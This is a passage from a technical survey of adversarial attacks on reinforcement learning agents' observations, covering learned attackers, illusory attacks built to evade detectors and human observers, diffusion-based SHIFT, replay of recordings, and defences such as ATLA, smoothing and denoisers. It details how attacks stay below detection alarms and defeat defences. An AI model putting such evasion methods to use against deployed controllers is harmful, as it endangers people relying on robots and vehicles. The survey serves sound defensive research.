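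The agent acts on the false state, while the environment continues from the true one. Zhang and colleagues describe $B(s)$ as usually a set of states near $s$, such as those within a sensor's measurement error, so that the observation is inaccurate but still meaningful. In experiments it is nearly always a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around $s$.

Now hold the agent's policy fixed and look at the same loop from the attacker's side. The attacker observes $s$ and chooses $\hat s\in B(s)$. The agent responds, and the environment moves to $s'$ with probability

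$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

as Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, write it. If the attacker's reward is minus the agent's, everything that matters depends only on $s$ and $\hat s$. This is again an MDP, in which the possible actions are false observations and the victim's network is part of the environment. Finding the worst-case attack is therefore itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can solve it by trial and error without the victim's weights, but it needs many practice episodes against the victim or a copy.

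The argument assumes that the victim has no memory. If it has one, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory.

The defender's problem is harder. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that the agent may have no optimal stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone and does best from every state. Several true states can lead to the same false observation, so earlier observations may contain information that the current one lacks.

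### Learned attackers and training against them

The follow-up paper introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The developer freezes the agent and trains an attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent, and repeats. The learned attacker on its own is called SA-RL. It is harder to use with image inputs because it has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step. In PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a trained network instead chooses a direction in which the policy is vulnerable, and an FGSM step then computes the perturbation along that direction.

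*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv et al., 2025) compares these attacks on simulated walking and running robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, a conventionally trained policy scored 5381 without an attack. At a budget of 0.15, random noise reduced the score only to 5329, while MAD, which looks for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities at each step, reduced it to 1768. SA-RL and PA-AD, which plan ahead, reduced it further, to −1398 and −3107. All four attacks had the same budget, so the size of the error in a false observation is a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows how the error was chosen.

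Training against the strongest attacker makes policies much steadier but much worse at their task. The table shows average scores without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks. The middle column is for policies trained against the strongest attacker, and the last is for BARPO, the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

| Task and budget | Conventional: no attack / worst | Strongest attacker: no attack / worst | BARPO: no attack / worst |
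|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

On Ant, the worst attack lowers the score of the policy in the middle column by less than 4%, but without an attack that policy scores two thirds lower than the conventional policy.

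Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off comes from the training process, not from the problem itself. They use a version of the SA-MDP in which $B^*(s)$ contains only those false states that leave the optimal action unchanged. In that version, the policy that performs best without an attacker is also the most robust. But training may miss this policy, because it improves policies in small steps and stops when no small step helps. A strong attacker adds many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but performs poorly. In a toy problem, about a third of the starting policies ended up at one.

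BARPO combines ordinary training with training against a weaker attacker, which tries to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising its score. This restores most of the lost performance, and on Hopper and Walker2d it outperforms conventional training. Under the worst attack, however, BARPO's policies still lost between 34% and 64% of their score.

### Steering the agent without its weights

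An attacker may want to cause a particular behaviour, not just a low score. For example, Yamabe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe making a self-driving car slow down at one crossing to cause congestion. CopyCAT also aimed for a particular behaviour, but computed its masks mainly from the victim's weights. Yamabe and colleagues' attacker instead demonstrates the desired behaviour a few times. It then trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrations from the victim's behaviour under attack, and rewards the attack when that network mistakes the victim's behaviour for a demonstration. By the MDP argument above, this works even if the attacker sees only the victim's observations, not its actions.

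In tests on robot-arm tasks (Meta-World), locomotion (MuJoCo) and small grid mazes (MiniGrid), the attack was competitive with attacks that use the victim's weights. Like a replay attack, it can work by only reading and writing observations, but the attacker must first train it on the victim's responses.

Training against score-minimising attackers did not help here, according to the conference slides of Yamabe and colleagues, because the defender cannot know which behaviour the attacker wants. They had more success with smoothing, which penalises a policy during training whenever a small change in the observation causes a large change in its action. The usual penalty applies equally throughout an episode and makes the policy worse at its task. Yamabe and colleagues derive a bound on the attacker's gain in which sensitivity early in an episode counts for more, because an early wrong action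 affects every later state. Their method, time-discounted robust training, therefore smooths most strongly at the start of an episode and less as it goes on. It did 28.2% better on the original tasks than uniform smoothing, with comparable robustness.

### Agents with a world model

Most of these experiments use policies that react to the current observation or a few recent ones. DreamerV3 instead learns a model of its environment and keeps a recurrent internal state that summarises what it has observed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIVA* that this state dilutes isolated perturbations, making attacks designed frame by frame much less effective.

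To use CIVA, an attacker needs the agent's weights. The attacker first computes 600 perturbations that lower the future reward estimated by the agent's critic. Each consists of 12,288 numbers, one for every colour value in a 64 × 64 image. A standard decomposition then extracts the 32 patterns that best describe these perturbations. During the attack, CIVA adjusts only the strengths of the 32 patterns and blends each new set of strengths with the previous one, so the perturbation changes slowly.

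The attack began after 200 steps and could change each colour value by at most 24 grey levels (a budget of 24/255). Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks, two of which appear here.

| Task | No attack | CIVA | One fixed pattern | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 952 | 704 | 731 | 935 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 18 | 7 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

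The 32 patterns account for much of the effect. On the walking robot, CIVA lowered the score by 26%, compared with 7% for 32 random patterns and 13% for an unrestricted search over all pixels. Each figure averages only five episodes, and Wang and colleagues report no spread. They describe the Pong result as a drop of 86%, which treats zero as the lowest possible score. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agent's score fell by 18 points out of a possible 42, and it still finished ahead.

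The fixed pattern deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The attacker computes one image in advance and adds it to every frame, and on two of the three tasks this did about as much damage as CIVA. Evidently an attacker can harm a recurrent agent's performance without a new attack at every step. Wang and colleagues did not test recordings. If their explanation is right, the agent's internal state would protect less against recordings than against a flickering perturbation, because successive recorded frames are consistent with one another.

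### Planning for the worst case at run time

Another defence accepts that the observation may be false and asks what the true state could be. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, study an agent that keeps a belief $M$, the set of true states consistent with its observations and actions so far. When it receives an observation $\tilde s$, it chooses

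$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\in M\cap B_\epsilon(\tilde s)} Q(m,a).$$

For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value over all the states it might be in, and takes the action for which that value is highest. It then discards the states that the observation has ruled out and works out where the rest could lead under the chosen action. The original method, by Sun and Zheng (2024), also uses this worst-case reasoning to train $Q$. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know whether the robustness comes from the training or from the agent's rule for choosing actions.

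The experiments used three small tasks. The first is a 5 × 5 grid where each step subtracts 1 point, gold adds 10 and a bomb subtracts 10, and episodes last at most 1000 steps. The attacker may report the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one. The second is a continuous version of the grid, 5 units wide, with a budget of 0.25. The third is CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, with a budget of 0.05 on each of four measurements.

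| Task | Condition | Ordinary Q-learning | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | No attack | 7.4 | −687 |
| Grid | Worst of 21 learned attackers and no attack | −969 | −744 |
| Continuous grid | No attack | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Continuous grid | Learned attacker | −18.1 | 1.3 |
| CartPole | No attack | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole | Random search for a harmful observation | 300 | 459 |
| CartPole | Learned attacker | 300 | 420 |

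Most of the protection came from the worst-case rule. On the grid, it beat the ordinary greedy rule in 90% of 500 training runs when both used the same worst-case-trained Q-function. On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to an ordinary network with no further training, and the resulting agent scored 500 under both random noise and the random search. The CartPole results come from only five training runs, and in one of those the worst-case agent did worse than the ordinary one under attack.

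The rule made each CartPole decision about 34 times slower, though a decision still took only 1.14 milliseconds. The more serious drawback is excessive caution, which explains the −687 on the grid. Even with no attacker, three or four cells usually remained possible, and when a bomb was nearby, often no action looked safe in all of them. In 70% of those episodes, the agent was still moving around the grid when time ran out.

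The grid also illustrates the earlier point about memory. Attackers who saw only the true cell brought the worst-case agent's average score to −159, while those who could also read its belief brought it to −435.

### Why a recording escapes the budget

Venkatesh and colleagues write that perturbations that change what an image shows, and so leave the $\epsilon$-ball, "sit outside this threat model". The comment refers to images from generative models, such as those of the SHIFT attack, but it also applies to a recording.

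In standard CartPole, an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians. A recorded observation can differ from the true one by up to 4.8 units in position and about 0.42 radians in angle, far more than the budget of 0.05 for each. In Pong, a replayed frame shows the ball in a different place, so the pixels at its true and false positions change by the full contrast between ball and background, which is much more than 24 grey levels.

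A replayed recording may differ from the current observation in only a few pixels, so whether it counts as a small change depends on how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_1$ budget that Huang and colleagues use, with $\epsilon=0.001$, the attacker may change a four-frame stack by the equivalent of 28 pixels going from black to white. Erasing a three-pixel ball and drawing it elsewhere in all four frames uses at most 24, so the recording fits within the budget if only the ball has moved. The fake ball in their experiment was a change of this kind.

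A small perturbation exploits an error in the network, since the picture still shows the same scene and a better network would choose the same action as before. In a replay, the network may make no error at all. Suppose an attacker records a frame of a clear path, for which the right action is to move forward, and replays it while a person is standing there. A policy without memory must respond to the frame the same way both times, so it is wrong in one case. Training cannot make the policy stop during the replay without also making it stop when the path is clear.

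Li and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, since their $B^*(s)$ contains only false states that call for the same action as the true one. Enlarging $B(s)$ to cover every frame an attacker might have recorded would not help either, because the worst-case agent would then have to treat almost every state as possible at every step. On the grid, it was already too cautious when the uncertainty was a single cell.

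Some evidence shows what happens when an attack exceeds the budget a defence can handle. In a small test with two training runs, Venkatesh and colleagues raised the budget for attacks on CartPole's pole sensors. The worst-case agent kept its score of 500 at budgets up to 0.05, but its score fell to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. In contrast, Kos and Song tested a narrower range and found that a Pong agent retrained on perturbed frames also withstood perturbations considerably larger than those it had trained on. The largest perturbation was only 0.01, and none changed the scene itself.

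The guarantee from smoothing weakens steadily as the change to the observation grows. If a change of 0.05 can move the action by at most 2% of its range, a change of 2.5 may move it across the whole range, so the guarantee no longer limits the action.

A replay can also start within the budget and exceed it later. On the earlier balancing machine, whose deviations grow by 10% per step, a starting mismatch of 0.005 exceeds a budget of 0.05 after 25 steps. A policy's guarantee for that budget holds only until then. If the replay is short and the machine is slow or stable, the mismatch might never exceed the budget.

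The worst-case agent would fail differently, because its belief is sure to contain the true state only while every observation is within the budget. Once the true state is more than $\epsilon$ away from the replayed one, the agent rules out the true state and plans for the worst case among states it is not in. If no candidate states are left, that is good evidence of an attack, but the grid program of Venkatesh and colleagues then trusts the observation and acts greedily on it. The set of candidates was never empty in the episodes they logged, all of which respected the budget.

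The attacker's decision process carries over to replay attacks with little change, unlike the defences. Let $B(s)$ be the same library of recorded observations for every state $s$. An attacker who sees the true state can then learn by trial and error which recorded frame to show at each moment. Against a policy without memory, the best such attacker does at least as much damage as any fixed sequence of frames from the library, so that damage is an upper limit on the harm from replaying them. A developer with a simulator could estimate this limit before deployment, although the estimate would be too low if the attacker were imperfectly trained.

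## Simulation experiments with plausible false observations

A perturbation budget keeps each false observation close to the true one, but it does not make successive observations consistent with each other. Under an ordinary attack, an agent that moves left may receive images that jitter in ways no movement could cause. The attackers in this section aim to produce observations that look real and follow from what the agent has already received. Recorded observations have both properties, so these experiments resemble replay more closely than those with small perturbations do, although the attacker still computes the false data.

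### Detectability as the constraint

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Attacks*, argue that earlier attacks on observations do a lot of damage but are easy to detect, either automatically or by eye. Their attacker accepts a limit on detectability. If $\nu$ is the attacker's rule for choosing false observations, the attacker solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\epsilon.$$

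$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of observation-action histories under attack and in normal operation. Here $\epsilon$ limits the statistical evidence of an attack in a whole history, whereas in the SA-MDP it limits the error in each observation. If $\epsilon=0$, the two distributions are identical and the attack is a perfect illusory attack. No test that uses only observations and actions can then detect it, however many episodes the defender collects.

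An earlier version, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), used a weaker condition. It required only that the observed history's probability under the agent's model of the world stay above a threshold. A one-step example from the later work shows why that is not enough. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. Each state has one right action, and a wrong action earns nothing.

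| True state | Probability | Reward for the right action | Ordinary attack shows | Perfect illusory attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 | B | B |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | A | A half of the time, B the other half |

Without an attack, the agent's expected return is $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1$. The ordinary attack always swaps the states, so the agent always acts wrongly and earns 0. Each false observation is common in normal operation, so a defence that rejects only observations below a low probability threshold would not rule it out. But the agent now observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so a defender who counts how often each state is observed will eventually notice the attack.

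The perfect attack restores the right proportions of A and B observations. It shows A only in half of the episodes that start in B, which is one third of all episodes. In another third of all episodes, the agent is in B, observes B and earns 1/2, so its expected return is 1/6. The attacker shows true observations in B rather than in A because the agent earns less for a correct action in B.

At intermediate values of $\epsilon$, the attacker trades damage against the time to detection. Suppose the attacker shows A in three quarters of the episodes that start in B. The agent's return falls to 1/12, and the divergence is about 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the full swap. With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the earlier formula for detection delay gives about 117 episodes for this attack and 30 for the swap. If one episode is enough to cause a crash, detecting either attack this late helps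 little.

### A false start followed by a simulation

Franzmeyer and colleagues also built perfect illusory attacks for longer tasks. Their method works when the distribution of starting states is symmetric about some point, so that the mirror image of a start is as likely as the start itself. The attack runs as follows:

1. The environment starts in a state $s_0$, and the attacker shows the agent its mirror image, $o_0$.
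2. The agent chooses an action $a_0$ for the state it was shown, and the real system carries out that action.
3. The attacker feeds $o_0$ and $a_0$ into a simulator and shows the agent the result, $o_1$.
4. The agent and attacker repeat the second and third steps, always continuing from the last false observation.

The agent in effect plays an ordinary episode in the simulator, while the real system receives the same commands from a different starting state. The attacker reads the true state only once, and after that the agent receives no information about the real system, as in a full-state replay.

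Unlike a recording, the simulation responds to the agent's actions, which matters when those actions vary from run to run. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, however, the simulated run is the same as a recording of a real run from the mirrored start, so replaying that recording would produce the same observations, actions and damage.

A replay can therefore meet the definition of a perfect illusory attack without a simulator. If the policy is deterministic, an attacker who replays a randomly chosen normal run from start to finish leaves the distribution of histories unchanged, for the reason given in the theory section. This holds only if the attacker uses each recording once. Replaying the same one every day would produce the same history every day, which a defender could notice by comparing episodes. A simulator avoids this repetition by generating a new history from each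 new start.

### Tests on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on CartPole, Pendulum, and two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a rod upright and hold it there. The running tasks lasted at most 300 steps. The agents trained without an attacker, and their weights then stayed fixed. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 200 episodes per seed.

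The learned illusory attacker is a reinforcement learning agent. It trains for 4 million steps, with a reward for lowering the victim's score and a penalty for false observations that depart from what the simulator predicts. Training raises the penalty's weight when recent departures exceed the limit and lowers it when they don't. This enforces consistency from one step to the next rather than the full KL constraint, which is hard to estimate. The error in estimating a probability distribution shrinks slowly in high dimensions. For HalfCheetah's observations, which have 17 numbers, halving the error takes about 38 times as much data.

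Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extends the exact constraint to two time steps in a small custom environment. Each further step is harder because its terms depend on the entire preceding history. Exact illusory attacks that are learned rather than constructed from a symmetry therefore remain limited to very short episodes.

To detect attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a detector on normal runs to score how unusual each step was. An alarm goes off when the running total of these scores grows too large, and they tuned it to go off in 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the agent's average score, followed by the share of episodes in which the alarm went off. The ordinary attacker was learned in the SA-MDP framework. Both this attacker and the learned illusory attacker could change each normalised measurement by at most 0.2, while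 the perfect attack had no such limit.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

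Staying hidden barely weakened the attack on CartPole but weakened it considerably on the running robots. At a smaller budget of 0.05, the alarm still detected the ordinary attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, but it detected the learned illusory attack in at most 1.5%.

None of the 1,000 attacked HalfCheetah episodes set off the alarm, although about 31 should have done so by chance, since the alarm goes off in 3.1% of episodes in normal operation. The false observations apparently fitted the detector's criteria for normal observations better than genuine ones do. A defender could treat a long run of episodes without an alarm as a warning, because 150 in a row would have a probability of only about 1% in normal operation.

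The last column is the most informative about replay. If the agents took their average actions instead of sampling, its scores are also what they would get under a full-state replay of a run with the mirrored start, since only the starting state is random in these tasks. Although the attacker never chooses an observation to provoke a bad action, the agents lost nearly all of their score on CartPole and HalfCheetah because their actions no longer depended on the real system.

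A rough calculation reproduces the CartPole result. The pole starts within 0.05 radians of upright, and the mirrored observation shows it leaning the other way. The agent balances this false pole, so nothing corrects the gap between it and the real one. In a linear approximation, the gap grows by about 8% per step, and the real pole should pass its limit of 0.21 radians after about 32 steps on average. The agent earns one point per step, so this is close to its score of 30.

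The Hopper agent lost only 29% of its score. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes. A policy like this depends less on feedback, so it loses less when an attacker cuts that feedback off.

### Defences and human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried two defences, randomised smoothing and ATLA. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every observation before the agent uses it, and differs from the training penalty described in the previous section. ATLA is the alternating training against learned attackers. The researchers measured damage as a percentage of the largest loss that any attack caused.

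Neither defence helped much at the larger budget. Smoothing reduced the damage from the ordinary learned attack by 15 percentage points, from 87% to 72%, and ATLA reduced it by 8 points. At the smaller budget, smoothing reduced it by 35 points and ATLA by 10. Under one weak attack on CartPole, smoothing increased the damage from 3% to 64%, presumably because the added noise itself made balancing harder.

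In an earlier draft by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the perfect illusory attack did 57% damage without a defence, 53% with smoothing and 65% after ATLA. Both defences make a policy less sensitive to errors in its input, but under this attack, as under a replay, the policy responds correctly to every observation it receives.

In the human study, ten graduate-level students first watched a normal video of each task. They then watched 18 clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, and said whether the system in each clip was the same as in the normal video. They did not know that the study was about attacks.

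| Clip | Judged to be a different system |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34% |
| Illusory attack | 32% |
| Ordinary learned attack | 81% |
| Minimum-norm perturbation (CartPole only) | 83% |

The participants could not tell illusory attacks from normal operation, but they also wrongly rejected a third of the normal clips. Ten students are too few to rule out a moderate difference in how people judge the two. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and an operator who watches one machine for months would have a better sense of its normal behaviour. The study does show that people notice ordinary attacks on simple systems, but a recording of normal operation would not look like those attacks.

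### Channels that the attacker cannot reach

The 2022 version proposed protecting some of the agent's sensors so that an attacker cannot alter them. It called these "realism feedback" channels, which later drafts renamed "reality feedback". In its example, an attacker falsifies a rescue robot's camera images but cannot reach its internal accelerometers. The robot can then compare the images with the accelerometer readings, or take an action whose result the accelerometers will measure.

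Franzmeyer and colleagues later tested the idea on CartPole, where the agent observes two measurements of the cart and two of the pole. They protected one pair and let the attacker falsify the other. The score without an attack was 500. An agent without special training scored 9.8 with the pole protected and 8.8 with the cart protected, no better than when the attacker could falsify everything. After training against an illusory attacker, it scored 182 with the pole protected and 16 with the cart protected.

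A genuine channel is therefore of little use to an agent that has not learned to rely on it. An agent can keep the pole upright for a while using only data on the pole, but these data do not show where the cart is, so the cart may eventually run off the end of the track. This could explain why the trained agent fell short of 500. Data on the cart reveal little about which way the pole is falling.

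Unlike training on damaged images, such training may well help against single-channel replay, because an agent that has learned to ignore an unreliable channel will ignore it whether the false data are computed or recorded. However, the designer has to know in advance which channel an attacker might reach, and the agent loses useful information when nobody is attacking.

### Defences that reconstruct the observation

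Another kind of defence tries to repair the policy's input without changing the policy. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) placed two recurrent networks between the sensors and the policy. Each network compresses a sequence of observations into a few numbers and then reconstructs the sequence.

The first network, the detector, learns to reproduce normal sequences. It does this badly for sequences unlike those it trained on, so it reports an attack when any measurement in the observation $o_t$ differs from the reconstruction $o'_t$ by more than a threshold:

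$$\|o_t-o'_t\|_\infty>C.$$

The second network, the denoiser, replaces the suspect observation with an estimate of the true one. Xiong and colleagues perturbed stored observations from normal runs and trained the network to recover the originals, so the robot never has to run under attack during training, which could make it fall and damage itself. Because the denoiser acts only after an alarm, the policy keeps its normal performance. Xiong and colleagues found the protection comparable to that of adversarial training.

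The method assumes that a false observation is a slightly damaged version of the true one, but a recording is not. The detector uses observations but not actions, so it is unlikely to reject a replayed sequence that was normal when recorded. It might detect the splice where the recording begins, but the denoiser would then replace one or two frames with its own estimates, after which the recording would look normal again.

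For agents that work from images, the more recent defences use diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from images and can therefore produce new ones from pure noise. DMBP uses one to estimate the true image from a short history of received images. DP-DQN adds one to Sun and Zheng's worst-case agent, described in the previous section, to narrow down which states the agent might be in.

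### SHIFT

Illusory attacks are hard to apply to cameras because the attacker has to generate convincing images. Wang and colleagues included an attack named Illusory among the baselines for CIVA, but it keeps the pixel budget and penalises distance from a prediction of the clean frame. The false image therefore still shows roughly the true scene, which makes the attack closer to an ordinary perturbation than to the original illusory attack.

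Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used a diffusion model to change the content of the images an agent receives. Their attack, SHIFT, can remove a pedestrian from a driving agent's view of a crossing. The attacker first trains the model on normal runs to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct normal frames, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unrealistic image.

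During the attack, the model starts from noise and produces a frame in five steps. At each step, the attacker adjusts the unfinished frame $\tilde s$ in two ways. The first is

$$\tilde s\leftarrow\tilde s-\Gamma\,\nabla Q^{\pi}\big(s_t,\pi(\hat s)\big),$$

where $\hat s$ is the frame that the model would currently end up with and $\Gamma$ sets the strength. The formula takes the action that the agent would choose after receiving $\hat s$ and evaluates it in the true state $s_t$. The adjustment moves the image towards one that leads to a worse action. The second adjustment lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which keeps the image realistic.

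SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the scene stays close to reality except for an important detail, such as the missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false history, so the agent follows an imaginary course. In the driving example, the car appears to have passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. They limited the attack to the most consequential steps, such as 25% of the total. Between those steps, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frames, while SHIFT-I continues the imaginary course without trying to provoke bad actions. The agent therefore sees no true frames once a SHIFT-I attack has begun, even at the 25% setting. The table shows average scores over ten runs. The first column is for an undefended agent,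 and the others are for agents defended by DMBP.

| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-I, 25% | SHIFT-I, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −9.8 | −14.0 | −20.2 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 65.4 | −184.8 | −256.2 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

DP-DQN did no better overall. Under SHIFT-I at 100%, it scored −21.0 in Pong, 10.6 in Freeway, −303.0 in Doom and 4.8 in AirSim. Three defences that smooth the policy (SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN) also failed, scoring −20.8 or lower in Pong under both versions at 100%.

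Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than half is fair for SHIFT-I, but SHIFT-O at 25% lowered the score of the agent with DMBP by only 9% in Freeway and 13% in Doom. True frames on the other steps evidently help the agent a good deal. The gap between the two versions at 25% is also the closest these experiments come to comparing interrupted and complete loss of live images.

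The effect of provoking actions under SHIFT-I varied by game. In Freeway, the attack did the most damage, lowering the score to 13.8, when Sun and colleagues used the action-provoking adjustment on only 15% of steps. In Pong, the score was about −20 at every setting, while in Doom more provocation did more damage. Without a run at 0%, the effect of false images alone remains uncertain, but in at least two games a self-consistent sequence of false images seems to cause most of the harm. A replay attack supplies such a sequence without the action-provoking adjustment.

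### Why the defences had looked strong

According to Sun and colleagues, these defences earned their reputation against attacks that can barely change what an image shows. A small change to every pixel leaves the ball or the pedestrian in the same place, so a denoiser can recover the original scene. The clearest evidence comes from Pong agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm. A gradient attack that changed each pixel by at most one grey level cut the undefended agent's score from 21 to −21. With DMBP, the agent scored 20.8 under the same attack, but SHIFT-I reduced the defended agent's score to −20.0.

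Results for rotated images suggest that the content of a change matters more than its size. Rotating the image by one degree changes many pixels by far more than the usual budget allows, but the ball stays in the same place relative to the paddles. The rotation lowered an undefended Pong agent's score to −20, and DMBP restored it to 14.6. The Freeway results are less clear, because rotation changed the DP-DQN agent's action on 27% of steps, slightly more than SHIFT-O did, but lowered the agent's score less.

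A replayed image also shows a different scene, with no damage for a denoiser to repair. A longer history would not necessarily help, because under SHIFT-I or a replay the history soon consists entirely of false frames, and a denoiser that relies on it will predict the next frame of the false sequence.

Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma in which current image attacks do only two of three things well: change the meaning of the scene, fit the history and stay close to the true trajectory. Small perturbations do not change the meaning. SHIFT-O can break with the history by making an object vanish abruptly, and SHIFT-I drifts away from the true trajectory. A moving replay has the same weakness as SHIFT-I, and one true frame can expose either.

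The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker than the evidence that it does damage. Sun and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT in Freeway, against at least 3.4 for the other attacks, but SHIFT optimises its images against the same autoencoder that measures this error. Two alarms based on how much the image changes between frames failed to detect SHIFT, but they also failed to detect a one-degree rotation. Neither alarm used the agent's actions. SHIFT-I does not use the agent's latest action when it generates an attack frame, to allow a wider choice of images, so a monitor that predicts the result of each action might detect it.

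A detector for AI-generated images also failed. It identified more than 95% of ordinary images from the diffusion model but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. The researchers had trained it only on the ordinary images, so a defender who also had examples of SHIFT's might do better. This kind of detector cannot catch a replay, because every replayed frame is a real camera image.

### What these attackers need and a replay attacker does not

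| Attack | Preparation | Reads the true state | Reads the agent's actions | Knowledge of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state replay | A recording | Not during the attack | No | None |
| Perfect illusory | A simulator and a symmetric distribution of starts | Once | At every step | None |
| Learned illusory | A simulator and 4 million practice steps | At every step | At every step | A copy to practise on |
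| SHIFT | A diffusion model trained on normal runs | At every step | Yes | The policy and its Q-function |

Sun and colleagues call SHIFT policy-agnostic, meaning that an attacker can use the same diffusion model against different agents in the same environment. The attacker still needs each agent's policy and Q-function to provoke bad actions. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker has access to the deployed defences.

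Some computed attacks require less knowledge. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, described earlier, needs no access to the policy and sends the victim no test inputs.

SHIFT is also limited in practice by its speed. It takes about 0.2 seconds to generate an 84 × 84 greyscale image on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for an agent that makes five decisions per second but not for a camera feed at 30 frames per second. A replay attacker only has to read stored frames, at whatever resolution the camera produced them.

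A simulator lets the attacker choose more freely when to begin. The false observations can start from the agent's current observation and diverge gradually, so the attacker avoids a visible jump without having to wait for a moment that matches a recording.

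## Experiments that falsify part of what the policy sees

When Franzmeyer and colleagues protected two of CartPole's four measurements, the true data helped only an agent that had trained to use them. Other researchers have also falsified part of a policy's input and left the rest live, though most were not studying replay. In their experiments, the harm depends heavily on how much the policy relies on the false input, and a policy may rely on it even when another, true input carries the same information.

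### Masked victims

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who controls the opponent in a two-player contest and can change the victim's observations only by moving the opponent's body. Each player is a simulated robot that observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

The experiments used four games. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two humanoids, and Sumo Ants is one between two four-legged robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained an adversary against each fixed victim for 20 million steps. In the first two games,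 the adversary never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted poses, and in You Shall Not Pass the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victims by replacing the opponent's joint positions in their observations with fixed values from a typical starting pose. They left the victims' weights and other inputs unchanged. These are the results for You Shall Not Pass, from 1,000 games per pairing.

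| | Normal victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent wins | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary wins | 86% | 1% at most |

A robot lying on the ground barely obstructs the runner, which can reach the line using only the data on its own body. The adversary won because its poses made the runner's network choose bad movements, and masking removed that influence. Masking also left the runner unable to respond to a blocker that really was in the way. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games of You Shall Not Pass, so strange behaviour alone did not explain the adversary's success.

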